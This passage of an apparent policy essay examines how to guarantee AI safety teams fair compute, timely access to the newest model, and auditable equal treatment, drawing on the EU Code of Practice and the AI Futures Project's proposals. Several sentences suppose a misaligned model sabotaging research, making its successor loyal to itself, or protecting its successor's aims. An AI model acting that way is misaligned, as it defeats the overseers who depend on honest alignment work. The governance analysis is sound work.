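The formula treats all hours in a category as equally good. Just as TV stations chose the cheapest slots inside the permitted time window, a developer could give the safety team servers that keep failing, or small groups of chips scattered across several buildings. Defining categories by cluster instead of chip model would prevent most of this. The safety team would also need the right to reserve its share of a cluster as one connected block, or it might never get 512 chips at once.

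### The newest model and a fair place in the queue

Guaranteeing the safety team a share of the hardware doesn't prevent model lag. If the hypothetical team's model were half as productive as the strongest internal model, its 20 percent share would produce only as much as a 10 percent share with the strongest model. The remedy is to require that the safety team get the strongest internal model within a fixed number of days after anyone first uses it outside testing.

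The exact deadline matters little for a team that uses the model as a tool. If time horizons double every four months, a 30-day delay shortens the time horizon of the model the team can use by about 16 percent and, on the rough conversion used earlier, reduces the team's output by about 4 percent. But a team that has to test the model before colleagues rely on it needs access by the first day. A team that studies the model's internals needs more than a chat window, and a small token allowance could make access to the newest model nearly worthless.

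A scheduler that ignores which team submitted a job could still put a safety team last. Small jobs tended to come last at both Meta and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a safety team may run many small tests. A better rule would let the safety team run the same share of its hours at top priority as capability teams do, and let it choose which jobs get that priority. If capability teams run 30 percent of their hours at top priority, the safety team may do the same. This would prevent a lab from meeting the floor by pushing safety work onto interruptible compute, while still allowing some interruptible jobs.

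Equal access can also mean very little if the comparison group has little access itself. Under the AI Futures Project's compute floors, capability research would have only 5 percent of the chips. If customers had priority on the rest, safety researchers could have the same access as capability researchers and still get only what customers left unused. Giving safety teams a share of each cluster's total use, including use by customers, avoids that problem.

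### An internal budget

A developer could instead have its teams buy chip time with internal credits, all at the same prices, and give safety research a fifth of the credits. The invented developer's whole cluster is worth $4.56 million a month at opportunity cost, so the safety budget would be $912,000. The safety team could spend it on 152,000 new-chip hours, or on more hours at a lower price if its experiments tolerate interruptions.

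This is the only one of the four rules that deals directly with unsuitable compute, because it lets each team pay for fast links only if it needs them. It would also let researchers buy compute time mid-quarter without an executive's approval, which OpenAI's Superalignment team needed.

A company could undermine the budget by giving other teams more credits. If it doubled everyone else's and left the safety team's unchanged, the safety team's share would fall from 20 to 11 percent, and the team could buy less at auction. The rule should therefore fix the safety team's share of all credits. The company could also keep its best cluster off the internal market. To prevent that, the rule would have to charge reserved chips to the team that reserved them. Credits can't solve model lag, because sharing a model doesn't use it up, so a budget still needs the access deadline.

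### "Appropriate" and "adequate" in the EU Code

European rules instead require enough compute for a given purpose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for companies whose models pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the most advanced models could cause. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

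Measure 8.2 of the European Commission's Code requires a signatory's management to oversee the allocation of resources to the staff who manage these risks. The resources must be "appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", and they include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and "computational resources". Under an appendix, teams that evaluate models must receive "adequate compute budgets", with enough for "sufficiently long" runs, for doing several runs at once and for repeating them. They must also have "adequate access to the model", including its internals where appropriate and the version with the fewest safety measures. For most risks and methods, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period under the Code.

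These words could rule out some dilution. Neither sets a quantity, so a company can't comply just by inflating a total. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, and hours that can't serve that purpose are unsuitable however many there are. In the earlier example, a six-hour agent task took 38 hours of chip time when it was interrupted every two hours. An evaluation team that had only such hours could reasonably argue that its budget did not allow "sufficiently long" runs. Access to an older model wouldn't be enough either, because the company has to evaluate the model it intends to sell.

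The wording is much weaker for open-ended research. Anyone can ask whether an evaluation team finished its tests, but it is hard to say how much compute is "appropriate" for understanding why models deceive people. Such research may not fall under Measure 8.2, which covers the management of risks from a company's own models. The Code's recitals only encourage companies to advance the state of the art in safety. Each company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which affect how much work it must do. A safety team could also have adequate compute while capability teams had far better chips.

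The timing also leaves a gap, because a company's staff could use a model for months before the safety team got the 20 days. The company must run lighter tests throughout development, but it doesn't have to complete the full risk assessment until it is ready to put the model on the market.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law by evaluating models, restricting access to the market and fining companies up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before then (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who chaired the drafting had wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, according to a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text, *Safety & Security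 Chapter*. They assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, which leaves two to seven of the 36 staff for each. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, so the unit could probably investigate a safety team's compute at one company, but not at all of them at once.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for the companies whose models pose systemic risk. The office could use such a request to ask about chips, priority levels and waiting times. Signatories must also keep track of their key risk management decisions and show them to the office when it asks.

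### What companies promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises resources for particular projects. As part of its plan for AI that can automate research, the company says it will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security. Anthropic reported in the policy's change log that it had launched those projects by April 2026. A promise to complete a project is harder to dilute than a promise of compute hours, since bad chips delay completion and earn no credit. But it protects only the projects on the list, and a company that falls behind can revise the list. Anthropic describes the goals in its separate safety roadmap as public goals it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments."

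The same policy could make an equal-access rule easier to check. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development activities and have AI analyse them for security threats and other problems. Those logs could presumably also show when each team first used a new model.

### A nine-month lag for everyone

Equal access can also mean that none of a company's researchers use the newest model. One of the AI Futures Project's options for slowing AI development would allow companies to do AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago. The delay would postpone when a model could sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself. The public would probably also get new models before the company's researchers did, which would give society more time to respond.

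The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the rule, but would drop these exemptions if they made it too complex or too easy to game.

Without an exemption, the safety and capability teams would both use tools with about a fifth of the newest model's time horizon, which would satisfy a bare equal-access rule. By the same rough conversion as before, a safety researcher would produce 18 to 32 percent less. Capability research would slow down too, giving the safety team more time before dangerous models arrived, so the net loss might be small.

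The loss would be much greater if the ban also covered studying the model itself. Taken literally, the ban applies to models that do or assist research, but the project wants to exempt testing, which suggests that the ban might otherwise cover it. A company could then sell a model that its own safety team was not allowed to examine for nine months. If the company had signed the EU's Code, it couldn't obey both rules, because the Code requires evaluations before the sale.

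Under a full exemption, a team labeled "safety research" would get a model nine months newer, so every capability team would want the label. The sabotage argument also applies to safety research, perhaps with more force, because a misaligned model acting to protect its successor's aims could do a lot of damage if used for alignment research.

A narrower exemption would let safety researchers study the new model from the first day but still require them to use older models as assistants. This would keep the most valuable access and most of the protection against sabotage. The line between studying the new model and using it as an assistant would sometimes be hard to draw, for example when researchers want it to monitor other copies of itself.

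The AI Futures Project suggests separating safety from capability work by requiring a minimum of published safety research and banning safety research on all other compute. Researchers could then use the newest model only for work they published. This removes most of the reason to cheat, but a team with results too dangerous to publish would need the auditors to approve redactions.

Enforcement would be hard even without exemptions. Lifland notes that an auditor would have to account for all of a company's compute and confirm that no internal job used a restricted model. Staff could also get around the restriction by sending research questions to the company's own public service or to a competitor's. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that it is hard to say when training ends, and that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on alignment. An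 access deadline for safety teams avoids the need to decide when training ends if it runs from the date of first internal use.

### Security, large runs and unused hours

Companies have good reasons to restrict unreleased models. Every additional person with access is another way for a model to leak, so a rule that gave every safety researcher a copy of the newest model would be reckless. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories should authorize "only required software and persons" for access to a model's parameters, the numbers that define it. Anthropic recommends strong internal compartmentalization, controls or monitoring for the most capable models.

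Security is a reason to limit how many people have access and on what terms, but it is rarely a reason to choose only people who work on capabilities. Suppose a company lets 60 of its 600 capability researchers handle the parameters, but none of its 50 safety researchers. Moving five of those clearances to the safety team would give both groups roughly the same rate of access without adding anyone. Other safety researchers could use the model through a protected interface. The Code similarly requires adequate access for evaluation teams, with accompanying security measures.

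A stronger objection to reserving a fixed share of every cluster is that it delays large training runs. Suppose a developer builds a cluster for one 90-day run. If the safety team takes a fifth of the chips, the run takes about 112 days. The developer could instead finish the run in 90 days and then give the safety team the whole cluster for 22.5 days. The team would get the same number of chip-hours and could run much larger experiments, and the developer would get its model three weeks earlier.

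The disadvantage is that the safety team goes three months without the newest chips, perhaps while it is preparing to test the model being trained on them. The rule could give the safety team its turn first, or let it accept hours on another cluster at the internal price. It should at least set a date by which the developer must return the hours, since without one the promise would resemble OpenAI's four-year pledge.

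Safety teams may also have too few researchers to use all the compute they get. If the hypothetical team used only 100,000 of its 152,000 equivalents, leaving the rest idle would waste $312,000 worth of compute a month.

Other teams could borrow the unused hours, but the scheduler would interrupt their capability jobs whenever the safety team wanted its chips back. Unspent credits could carry over for a limited time, so that the safety team has no reason to run pointless jobs at the end of each quarter. A surplus that lasts a year probably means that the floor is too high or that the company has hired too few safety researchers. The company controls hiring, so a surplus shouldn't automatically lower the floor.

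### Checking that access is equal

An auditor could compare queue times by pairing each safety job with a capability job that needed the same type and number of chips and entered the queue at about the same time. If the scheduler treats the teams equally, the safety job should wait longer in about half the pairs. With 400 independent pairs, equal treatment would usually produce a figure between 45 and 55 percent, so 60 percent would be strong evidence of unequal treatment. Jobs from the same project often have similar waits, so a real audit would need more pairs.

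Matching can hide the worst cases, because a capability team with a reserved cluster never enters the queue and a safety team that has stopped asking for 1,024 chips has no long waits on record. The auditor should also count reserved chips and submit test jobs under both teams' accounts. A ten-minute test on 1,024 new chips uses about 171 chip-hours, which costs roughly $1,000 at the invented developer's prices. For model access, the auditor could compare when anyone first used each model outside testing with when the safety team first did.

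Safety researchers know what they have given up, so a confidential survey could ask them which model they used last week, how long their last large job waited, and which experiments they dropped because they didn't expect to get the chips. Capability researchers should answer the same questions. Nearly every AI researcher wants more compute, so the safety team's complaints are little evidence of unequal access unless they are more common or more serious than everyone else's.

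Confidentiality is difficult in small teams. Superalignment had roughly 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, and a manager could probably guess who had written a detailed complaint. An outside body could collect the answers and share only the totals with the company. For the most sensitive questions, each person could secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" on heads and tell the truth on tails. If 75 percent say yes, the true figure is about 50 percent, and any one person's "yes" may just mean the coin came up heads. But in a team of 25 where half have a complaint, the coin tosses add a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the method would detect only widespread problems.

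Staff also need protection when they speak openly. The European Commission's Code gives examples of a healthy risk culture, including staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and companies not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. These examples are not separate duties, and a company might argue that a complaint about compute queue times isn't about systemic risk. Staff can complain through a whistleblower tool that the AI Office has launched, as Mätzler notes.

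All these checks require access to the company. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, and that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit began to restrict its training. A third reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right of entry. An auditor of safety compute would need a similar right to the scheduler's records, or the company could end the comparison as soon as it showed that the safety team was waiting longer.
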